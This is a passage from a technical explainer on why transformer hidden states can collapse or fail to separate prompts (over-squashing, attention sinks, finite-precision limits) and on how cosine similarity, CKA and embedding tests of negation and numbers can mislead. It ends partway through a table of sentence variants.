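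Errors near the end of a list can also occur without collapse. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list 27% of the time. In lists of 20 letters, Qwen3.5-9B found 84% of items by position from the start but only 16% by position from the end. It could count the items in such lists almost perfectly. These lists are short and varied, so the model seems to have trouble locating items from the end rather than preserving them.

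### Over-squashing

The term over-squashing comes from research on graph neural networks, in which each node repeatedly combines its vector with those of its neighbours. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) describes over-squashing as compressing too much information into vectors of a fixed size, and distinguishes it from over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes the vectors alike.

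Barbero and colleagues measure over-squashing by how much the final state $y_n$ changes in response to a tiny change in the input vector $v_i$ of token $i$. Information can travel from position $i$ to the last position along many paths, which at each layer either stay in place or move to a later position. The bound adds up the contributions of all these paths:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i} \right\rVert \leq C \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n} \; \prod_{\text{steps}} w.$$

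The weight $w$ of a step is the attention weight between its two positions, scaled to allow for normalisation. If the step stays in place, $w$ is larger by 1, because the layer adds the old vector to its output. The constant $C$ depends on the model.

For a five-token prompt in a three-layer model with equal attention and no scaling, the bound works out as follows:

| Token | Paths to the last position | Share of the bound |
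|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 14% |
| 4 | 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 1 | 22% |

Early tokens have more paths, which is consistent with Gemini's better performance on the first digit. The last token has only one path, but its vector passes directly through every layer. The shares form a U shape. Language models' accuracy at finding information in long texts often has a similar shape, with the best results near the start and end. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage at the end to a learned preference for recent tokens. In this example, carrying the old vector forward is enough to produce that advantage.

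They also prove that, in a special case, the final state becomes sensitive only to the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. They note that many mechanisms prevent this in practice.

The bound is weak evidence that a model has lost a particular token. It is an upper limit on sensitivity, and $C$ may be so large that it rules out little. The calculation also holds the attention weights fixed, although changing a token can redirect attention and so have a much larger effect. Even if sensitivity is low, the hidden state can still depend on the token.

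### Attention to the first token

Trained models often direct most of their attention to the first token, usually the start token, even though it has little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep models from mixing information too much. In one Gemma 7B head they examined, the start token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it left the hidden state nearly unchanged.

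They predicted that larger models and models trained on longer texts would need stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. When they trained small models on texts of different lengths, sinks were almost absent with 128-token texts and much more common with longer ones, while performance on held-out text was similar.

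A sink can help the toy head preserve a count. Suppose the start token gets 100 times as much attention as each copy, so the output is $n/(n+100)$. The gap between the outputs for 50 and 51 copies is then about 12 times as large as with equal attention, and bf16 stores them as 171/512 and 173/512. The gap still shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the sink only delays the point at which bf16 rounds the outputs for consecutive counts to the same value.

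The same sink makes it harder to detect a changed token. If one of 50 copies changes its value from 1 to 2, the output rises by 0.020 with equal attention but only 0.007 with the sink. In the 2025 paper's experiment, replacing "greatest" with "best" in a passage about Shakespeare likewise changed Gemma's states much more without the start token than with it. The paper presents this as evidence that sinks make models robust to small changes, but this robustness also makes it harder to recover the exact wording from later states.

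Removing the start token may also disrupt the model in other ways. When the same researchers removed it from a small model that had always seen it in training, the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra change in Gemma's states could therefore come from running the model outside its normal conditions.

Too much mixing can also cause rank collapse, in which the states at all positions in a prompt approach their average. *The Devil is in the Spectrum* (2026) distinguishes this collapse, which develops with the number of layers, from collapse that develops with the length of the prompt. Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse. If the distance between the full set of states and its average is less than $\Delta/2$, each state is within $\Delta/2$ of that average, so the last two states are less than $\Delta$ apart.

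Comparing the states at the last two positions of a prompt also compares two prompts. No position depends on later ones, so the state at the second-to-last position is the last-token state of the same prompt without its final token. Rank collapse would therefore bring together the last-token states of all the prompt's prefixes, from its first token alone to the whole text. But the last two states can be almost identical without rank collapse, because earlier states can remain far apart.

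### More prompts than states

At finite precision, simple counting shows that some prompts must collide. A bf16 number has 16 bits, so a vector of 4,096 such numbers has 65,536 bits and at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 carries $\log_2 128{,}256 \approx 17$ bits. These are the sizes for Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts of $n$ tokens outnumber the possible last-token states when

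$$n > \frac{65{,}536}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 3{,}860.$$

Beyond that length, some token sequences must share a last-token state, whatever the model's architecture or training.

This argument doesn't show which sequences collide, and those sequences could be extremely rare. If a model spread its prompts evenly over all possible states, two random prompts would collide with probability $2^{-65{,}536}$. The limit also applies to arbitrary token sequences, and natural text is much more predictable. If natural text carries about 3 bits per token, there aren't more possible texts than states until the texts are about 22,000 tokens long.

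This limit doesn't apply if we keep the states for all positions, because each new 17-bit token adds another 65,536 bits of state. Two prompts with the same last-token state at the final layer get the same next-token prediction, but predictions after further tokens may still differ because the model also uses the earlier positions when it processes them.

Two long runs of ones that differ in length by one remain hard for the model to tell apart, even when all the states are available. The longer prompt has one more state, so counting the states would distinguish them easily. But the model computes the state at the next position using weighted averages of the earlier states, and one more copy changes those averages very little.

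### Why "never equal" is compatible with "arbitrarily close"

In exact arithmetic, the injectivity theorem and the collapse theorem don't contradict each other. If a prompt can contain at most $K$ copies, the smallest gap between outputs of the toy head is

$$\frac{1}{K(K+1)}.$$

This is positive for every $K$, but it falls below any chosen tolerance when $K$ is large enough. The injectivity theorem covers prompts up to a fixed maximum length, for which the separation margin is almost surely positive. The margin can tend to zero in the collapse theorem because the length grows without limit.

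| Result | Conclusion | Arithmetic | Prompt length | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injectivity theorem | Different prompts almost surely have different last-token states | Exact | Any fixed maximum | Analytic activation functions, learned position vectors, random initialisation |
| Collapse theorem | One more copy of the last token eventually makes less difference than any tolerance | Exact | Grows without limit | Softmax attention, bounded states, positional information that fades with distance |
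| Counting limit | Some prompts share a last-token state | Finite precision | Above about 3,860 tokens in the example | None about how the model computes its states |

Barbero and colleagues conclude from collapse and finite precision that a model must eventually miscount. Once two prompts with different counts have the same stored state, the model gets at least one of them wrong. Being close doesn't guarantee that a particular pair of states will round to the same values, since close numbers can round differently. The 4-bit experiment rounded stored copies of the states, but a model running in bf16 also rounds during its calculations, so a small difference can disappear before a later layer amplifies it.

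The two theorems also treat position differently. The injectivity proof uses a learned vector for each position. The last tokens of the two prompts then start from different vectors, so the second step of the collapse proof fails. The collapse proof instead assumes that positional information fades with distance, which rotary embeddings don't guarantee. Llama and Gemma models use rotary embeddings, so neither proof strictly covers them.

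## What cosine similarity and CKA can and cannot detect

Researchers often use a similarity score instead of a distance when they look for lost distinctions in ordinary text rather than in long runs of one token. The score is usually cosine similarity or centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both ignore some differences by design, and both can be close to 1 for reasons unrelated to the inputs.

### Distance, cosine and CKA

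The Euclidean distance between two states $u$ and $v$ is

$$\lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}.$$

It is zero only if the states are identical. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths, so the different states (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a similarity of exactly 1.

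If two states have the same length, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ times that length. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 14% of the length, and 0.9999 to 1.4%. Storing a vector in bf16 moves it by at most about 0.4% of its length, so this rounding can make two states identical only if their cosine is above roughly 0.99997. Two states with a cosine of 0.99 therefore remain distinct, even after rounding to bf16.

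Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing two sets of states. Put the states for $n$ inputs in a matrix $X$, one row per input, and the corresponding states from another layer, model or condition in $Y$. Subtract the mean from each column. Linear CKA, the usual version, is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F},$$

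where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to picture it. For each set, make an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between every two inputs' states. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it is high when inputs that are similar in one set are also similar in the other.

The scores react differently when the same change affects every state in one of the two sets:

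| Change to every state in one set | Distance between paired states | Cosine of paired states | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 10 | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Rotate | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Add the same vector | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore rotations but not every reversible linear change. Two networks can learn the same thing with their units in a different order, and a score that reacted to reordering, which is a kind of rotation, would fail to show that they match. A score that ignored every reversible linear change would give the same result for all representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs, provided that the inputs' states are linearly independent. It would therefore be useless for comparing 4,096-dimensional states on 1,000 prompts.

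### A shared component raises cosine

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98. They share the first entry, so only the second distinguishes them. If 10 is the average first entry across many inputs, subtracting that average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. If the shared entry were 100 instead of 10, the cosine before subtraction would be 0.9998.

The mean has to come from a larger set of inputs than the pair being compared. Subtracting the pair's own mean leaves two opposite vectors, so the cosine would be −1 for any two distinct vectors.

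Suppose that every state is a shared vector $\mu$ plus an individual part of length $s$, perpendicular to $\mu$. Two inputs with unrelated individual parts then have a cosine of about

$$b = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\lVert \mu \rVert^2 + s^2}.$$

If the part shared by all hidden states accounts for a fraction $b = 0.99$ of their squared length, everything that distinguishes one input from another is in the remaining 1%. For a pair with cosine $c$, the cosine between their individual parts is $(c-b)/(1-b)$, so a pair with cosine 0.995 has individual parts with cosine 0.5.

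Researchers call hidden states anisotropic when they point in similar directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured this in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 by averaging the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh points out that a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word would normally suggest that context made little difference. If random words averaged 0.99, the same 0.95 would suggest that context made a large difference, because the two uses would be less similar than random words are on average.

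The effect is just as strong in newer models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine between random states in 21 models. They also counted the principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the states vary along them) needed to cover 98% of the variance at one layer of each model:

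| Model | Average cosine of random states | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |

Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B have the same average cosine but very different geometry. Subtracting the mean would probably fix the problem in OPT, where the remaining variation is spread over thousands of directions, but in Qwen two directions would still dominate the score. Holmström and colleagues found that information about which language a text is in lies mostly outside those dominant directions.

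Cosine similarity also depends on which vectors are compared. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated subjects in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. The final states had an average cosine of 0.9999, while averages over all positions had a cosine of 0.453. The final states for a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement differed in the third or fourth decimal place, but their entries were only a few thousandths in size. The average of 0.9999 is also still below the bf16 limit of 0.99997.

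### A few entries can decide the score

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced much of the anisotropy in older models to one to five entries of the vector, which they call rogue dimensions. In the final layer of XLNet, one of the 768 entries had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. After they removed this entry, the recalculated cosines explained less than 3% of the variance in the original ones. Most of the pairs that had seemed most alike were not the most alike across the other 767 entries.

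They then set individual entries to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, removing the entries that dominated the cosine hardly changed the predictions, so cosine similarity there mostly reflected entries that the models barely used.

Very large entries can still be useful to a model. Timkey and van Schijndel found that removing a rogue dimension often changed predictions more than removing an ordinary one. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes entries hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. These entries influence attention, and removing them can make a model worse. They usually appear at a single token position and hardly vary between inputs, so a model can depend on them even though they carry almost no information about how two prompts differ.

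Their size also varies between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A cosine of 0.98 could therefore be normal in one model and unusually high in another.

Cosine similarity also depends on token position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine above 0.99 between tokens at the first position of different texts, compared with 0.62 at other positions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the state at the position with the massive activation also stays nearly the same across inputs. Later tokens can't affect the first position in these models, so high similarity there isn't evidence that the model has lost the rest of the prompt.

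Standardisation reduces the influence of dominant entries. It subtracts each entry's mean over a large sample and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the resulting cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries also vary a lot between inputs.

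Cosine can also miss information in models designed to produce similarity scores. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested how well embedding models capture the similarity of physical measurements. For e5-large-v2, the rank correlation between cosine and the correct ordering was 0.36. A linear probe on the same vectors, which could weight each entry's difference separately, reached 0.48. For bge-m3, the probe raised the correlation only from 0.37 to 0.40.

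### The scale of each entry can be arbitrary

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) describe a more basic problem. They study recommendation models that learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

Suppose a model represents a user as (2, 4) and two items as (1, 1) and (1, −1), and predicts with dot products. The predictions are 6 and −2, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first entry of both items by 3 and dividing the user's first entry by 3 leaves the predictions unchanged, but the items become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.8. Since the predictions are the same in both cases, the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either cosine.

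Whether the vectors can be rescaled in this way depends on what training penalises. If it penalises only the size of the predictions, every such rescaling is an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues show that, in one special case, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. If training penalises the user and item vectors separately, the cosines are unique, but they may not match what people mean by similarity.

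Steck and colleagues prove this only for linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. The argument doesn't carry over exactly to a transformer's hidden states. Rescaling one entry changes the vector's length, and the next normalisation step divides by a quantity that depends on all the entries, so later weights can't simply undo the change. Immediately after normalisation, however, the model multiplies each entry by a learned factor, and the following weights can compensate for any non-zero rescaling of those factors. The cosines between vectors taken at that point can therefore change without changing the model's output, as in the linear models.

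### CKA does not compare two inputs

CKA needs a set of inputs. With one input, subtracting the mean leaves only zeros, so the score is undefined. With two inputs, each set of states has only one distance to compare, so the score is always 1 unless the two states in either set are identical.

CKA can still help researchers study edits to inputs. The rows of $X$ hold the original inputs' states, and the matching rows of $Y$ hold the states of their edited versions. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses this kind of design to compare a model's states with and without a system prompt.

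In this design, CKA can be 1 whether or not the edits change the states. If no edit has any effect, $Y$ equals $X$, so every original collides with its edited version and CKA is 1. If every edit adds the same large vector, no original collides with its edited version, but subtracting the column means removes the vector, so CKA is again 1. A score below 1 shows that at least some edits changed the states.

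*The System Prompt Illusion* uses CKA as a proxy for how much a system prompt changes the states, based on a proof that a small change can lower CKA only slightly. A low score is therefore evidence of a large change. However, a large change can also leave CKA high, because shifting or rotating all the states together does not affect it. The paper acknowledges that equal CKA values do not imply identical states.

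CKA can also miss collisions between different inputs within a set. Take 1,000 states of length 1, all nearly perpendicular. Their table of dot products has 1,000 ones on the diagonal and roughly zeros elsewhere. Now make a second set in which the second state is a copy of the first. Its table has two more ones, where the first and second inputs meet. The cosine between the tables is

$$\frac{1000}{\sqrt{1000}\,\sqrt{1002}} = \sqrt{\frac{1000}{1002}} \approx 0.999.$$

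Subtracting the column means makes almost no difference. With 50 separate collisions, the score is still $\sqrt{1000/1100}$, or 0.95.

This insensitivity applies to any small change in the table. *AttnDiff* (2026) proves that if the relative difference between the two tables is $\varepsilon$, CKA falls by at most $2\varepsilon^2$. One collision among the 1,000 states changes the table by about 4.5%, so CKA can fall by at most about 0.004. It actually falls by 0.001.

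CKA can be even higher when far more information disappears. Suppose that states vary along two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along the second, and that the second records whether a sentence is negated. Deleting the second direction merges every pair of states that differs only in negation, yet CKA between the original and reduced sets is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.99995.$$

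CKA weights each direction by the fourth power of its spread, so the first direction counts 10,000 times as much as the second.

### Testing the scores against known answers

Kornblith and colleagues tested whether CKA could match corresponding layers in different networks. They trained ten image-recognition networks with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points, then looked for the most similar layer in another network for each layer in one network. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method. In transformers, all the scores they tried did reasonably well.

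High CKA between layers can correspond to similar classification accuracy. In one very deep network, more than half of the layers had very high CKA with the last layer. The accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer stopped rising with depth less than halfway through the network, which suggests that the later layers contributed little.

These tests support CKA as a way to compare layers as a whole, but they don't show whether it can detect the loss of a small distinction. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) come closer to testing that. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one by one, starting with those of lowest variance. After each deletion, they measured how well a probe could distinguish positive from negative film reviews. Their threshold was the typical difference between two BERT models trained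 from different random starting points.

| Score | Components deleted before the score passed the threshold | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

The probe's accuracy started at 80%, and guessing would give 50%. CKA therefore showed an unusual difference only after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible. It depends on squared differences in spread, so directions with moderate variance count for more than they do in CKA.

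No similarity score was best in every test by Ding and colleagues. CKA tracked probe accuracy slightly better than the other scores when they compared layers at different depths, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 on sentiment. CKA did worst when they deleted components, at 0.75 compared with 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. None of the scores predicted which models would do well on unusual questions involving numbers.

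Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA can also fall when nothing useful has changed. They prove what happens if some of the states move together in one direction while the rest stay in place. As the distance moved grows, CKA between the old and new sets tends to

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x \rVert^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}.$$

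Here $S$ is the smaller group, $\rho$ is its share of the states, $\bar{x}_S$ is its mean before the move, and $D$ estimates how many dimensions the states effectively use. If one typical state out of 10,001 moves away and $D = 100$, the limit is 0.001, even though the other 10,000 states are unchanged.

One experiment moved a group of image representations in a direction that kept the classes separate. A single linear classifier could still sort both the old and new versions with over 90% accuracy, but CKA between the two versions fell to nearly zero. Moving a single point could also make CKA very low, but the point had to move much farther.

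Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce whatever CKA values they chose while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The original was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version with CKA pushed up between all its layers and 85.4% for one with CKA pushed down. They also made the grid of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree. The network raised the scores by moving its representations of some images from one class far away from everything else. Ordinary training has no such objective, but outliers also occur naturally, and massive activations are an obvious source of them in transformers. Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and they recommend using several measures together.

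Holmström and colleagues recently compared states for 1,012 sentences translated into ten languages, then checked whether each similarity score predicted how well a model trained on a task in English could do it in other languages. Across the 21 models, CKA had no association with this ability. BLOOM-560M had a higher CKA than Qwen3-8B (0.66 vs. 0.63) but did much worse on the tasks (0.44 vs. 0.67). A score based on whether a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's failure to the greater weight it gives high-variance directions.

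CKA and cosine sometimes agree. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) compared layers within an image transformer and found that average cosine, after subtracting the mean, followed nearly the same pattern as CKA. Its explanation is that each layer adds to the previous state, so the states rotate little from layer to layer. These comparisons were of the same input at different layers, so they don't show that either score can distinguish two similar inputs.

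### Too few inputs for the number of dimensions

In high dimensions, even unrelated random vectors can produce a high CKA. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two random sets. If both have $n$ inputs and $p$ dimensions, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}.$$

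For 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.80. The value is high because each vector has a large dot product with itself, which gives both tables of dot products large diagonals that match whatever the inputs are. The formula assumes that variance is spread evenly over the dimensions, so the bias should be smaller if a few directions hold most of it.

Murphy and colleagues compared brain recordings of people looking at pictures with image networks' activations for the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched. Shuffling barely changed standard CKA for fMRI recordings and did not change it for MEG recordings. Debiased CKA, which removes the diagonal's contribution, was about zero for shuffled and random data. For correctly matched data, it showed a small similarity with fMRI and none with MEG.

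Debiased CKA is still poor at finding collisions. Suppose the 1,000 nearly perpendicular states in the example are random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Without the diagonal, each table contains about half a million small dot products, each counted twice. One collision replaces one of these with a 1 and slightly alters about a thousand others, so the debiased score is still about 0.99.

Using more inputs also reduces the bias. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. A larger sample makes the score more stable but further reduces the effect of each collision.

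Unlike the diagonal, noise can lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical sets of states can reduce CKA to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions the original states use and $n$ is the number of inputs. With $k = 10$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is about 0.1. One could still recover everything by ignoring the noisy directions, so a low CKA does not show that information has disappeared either.

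### What to compare a score with

Suppose that someone edits one word in each of many prompts and finds an average cosine of 0.995 between the original and edited states. The number means little without others from the same model, layer and token position. These values are invented for illustration and assume states of equal length:

| Pair | Cosine | Rescaled so that unrelated pairs score 0 | Distance as a share of length |
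|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.99 | 0 | 14% |
| Prompts with one word edited | 0.995 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Paraphrases | 0.997 | 0.7 | 7.7% |
| Same prompt at two precisions | 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.4% |

The first baseline is the cosine similarity between unrelated prompts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that unrelated questions averaged above 0.90 in several Qwen models, and corrects its scores for this separately in each model and layer. Measuring the baseline is safer than assuming it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured cosines between what neighbouring Llama layers added for different tokens. Their standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, because the vectors cluster in fewer dimensions. The equivalent baseline for CKA comes from shuffling the rows of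 one matrix, as Murphy and colleagues did.

Comparing paraphrases shows how far states move when the wording changes but the meaning stays roughly the same. In the invented example, the one-word edits move the states further than paraphrasing does, even though their cosine is 0.995. If the edits had been negations and had moved the states less than paraphrasing did, this would suggest that the score is more sensitive to wording than to meaning, but it wouldn't show that the negation was missing from the states.

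Centring subtracts a mean computed over a large and varied sample, which removes the component the hidden states share. If a few entries still dominate, standardising is better, although it can enlarge entries that contain mostly noise. Neither method weights the entries by how much the model uses them, and directions with little variance can still affect the model's behaviour.

The noise floor is how much the state for one prompt moves when only the numerical details change, for instance between bf16 and 32-bit arithmetic. In the table, the edited pairs are more than 20 times as far apart as the two states computed for the same prompt, so numerical error can't explain the difference. This comparison has to include the smallest distance as well as the average, because 1,000 pairs with an average cosine of 0.995 could still include several exact collisions.

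## Sentence pairs that differ in one word

Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while barely changing its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using the SONAR embedding model and a 44-word sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "funding may be available" to "funding may not be available" produced an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original. Changing it to "funding may very well be available" produced a similarity of 0.96, so the contradiction was closer to the original than the near-restatement was.

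At a cosine of 0.98, the two embeddings are still clearly distinct, about 50 times as far apart as the largest bf16 rounding error. It's less clear whether SONAR represents negation poorly or cosine similarity is a poor way to detect it.

Most experiments on this question compare an original sentence with a paraphrase and with an edited version that has one important change, such as a negation, a different number or a swap of who did what to whom. The model passes if the original's embedding is closer to the paraphrase's than to the edited version's.

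### Why one word changes an average so little

Many embedding models, including SONAR, average the final vectors of all the tokens in a text. Suppose a sentence has 30 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Replace one token with another whose vector is perpendicular to all of these. The two sums share 29 vectors, so their dot product is 29, and each sum has length $\sqrt{30}$. The cosine is

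$$\frac{29}{\sqrt{30}\,\sqrt{30}} = \frac{29}{30} \approx 0.967.$$

Dividing by 30 to get the averages doesn't change the cosine. It is the same whether the edit replaces "now" with "not" or "a" with "the", because the calculation uses only the number of tokens. In a three-token sentence, the same replacement would give a cosine of 0.67.

Similarly, inserting $k$ new tokens into a sentence of $n$ tokens gives a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+k)}$. For 44 tokens, this is 0.989 for one insertion and 0.978 for two, so the second word roughly doubles the loss of similarity. In the Fulbright example, the loss also doubled, from 0.02 for "not" to 0.04 for "very well". The number of inserted words is enough to explain why the negation scored higher, though one rounded example can't establish that it was the cause.

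Swapping words is harder to detect because an average of fixed word vectors ignores word order, as the sum does in the "dog bites man" example. A transformer avoids this because each token's vector also depends on its context. One edit can therefore change the vectors of all the other tokens, so the cosine from a real model can be well below the toy value. A component shared by all embeddings, described in the section on cosine similarity and CKA, can instead raise the cosine.

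In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues tested how context affects number embeddings, using 1,000 sentences about a shareholder that differed only in the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. The cosine similarities between sentences with neighbouring numbers were close to 1, and clearly higher than those between the bare numbers. They conclude that the context takes up most of the embedding's capacity. However, the toy average shows the same effect without any limit on capacity, because the number is a smaller part of a longer text. The effect doesn't require averaging either, since the model they used, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, takes its embedding from the last token, which receives information from the rest of the sentence through attention.

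### Questions about numbers

Deng and colleagues also gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers, "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The correct answer had the higher cosine similarity with the question in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was highest, at 62%, for numbers such as 0.8, and no better than guessing for four-digit integers.

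This is strong evidence against using cosine to answer such questions, but weak evidence that the embeddings have lost the numbers. An embedding could record every number perfectly, place nearby numbers close together, and still fail. For a question about values above 200, the answers 220 and 180 are equally far from 200, so cosine would not reliably favour the right one. To pass, the embedding of "above 200" would have to be closer to every larger number than to any smaller one.

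A model can also average near 50% while responding consistently to numbers. A model that always preferred the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong. Half the questions were of each kind, so it would score 50% even though it distinguished every pair of numbers. Deng and colleagues found markedly higher accuracy on "above" questions, which suggests something like this happened.

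### Negations, antonyms and swapped roles

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) converted each sentence into a graph of its meaning, edited the graph and generated a new sentence from it, so that they could control what changed. They kept an edited sentence only if a separate model classified it as contradicting the original with over 90% confidence. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly all of them.

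Across 29 embedding models, the edited sentence was at least as close to the original as the paraphrase was in these shares of cases:

| Edit | Failures |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with its antonym | 31% |
| Add a negation | 29% |
| Swap two roles | 21% |
| Remove a detail | 10% |
| Replace a word with a more general one | 9% |

These rates depend heavily on the paraphrases. Li and colleagues used two collections and measured word overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two sentences share divided by the number of distinct words in either. The paraphrases' average overlap with the originals was 0.90 in one collection and 0.40 in the other, which ChatGPT wrote. Both collections had the same five kinds of edits.

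| Model | Correct with overlapping paraphrases | Correct with reworded paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 96% | 82% |
| LaBSE | 97% | 55% |
| komninos | 91% | 33% |

The last model averages fixed word vectors, so it can't represent which word a "not" applies to. It still did well when the paraphrases reused the original's words, but chose the contradiction two times out of three when they didn't. So a model's score on this test, whether high or low, doesn't necessarily reflect how it handles negation.

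Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity, and negated the first sentence of each pair. The table shows how often the negation was closer to the original than the second sentence was, averaged over the embedding models:

| Human similarity rating of the pair, from 0 to 1 | Negation was closer |
|---|---|
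| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

The first row isn't a failure, because "The horse is not white" is about the same subject as "The horse is white", and most people would call it more similar than a sentence about something else. The last row is the problem, because its pairs meant nearly the same thing. People rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96. With the model bge-base, the cosine was 0.88 for this pair and 0.96 for the first headline and its negation. But the second headline also changes several words, while the negation keeps nearly all of them.

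### Matching the amount of shared wording

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. A test with naturally written sentences therefore compares small edits that change the meaning with large edits that preserve it. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tried to separate the effect of edit size from the effect of a change in meaning.

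For each of 20 original sentences, the study used four variants. These examples are invented, for the instruction "Withhold the study drug from anyone with chest pain":

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Withhold the trial drug from anyone with chest pain | Patients whose chests hurt must not receive this medicine |
| Opposite instruction | Administer the study drug to anyone with chest pain | Patients whose chests hurt must receive this medicine |

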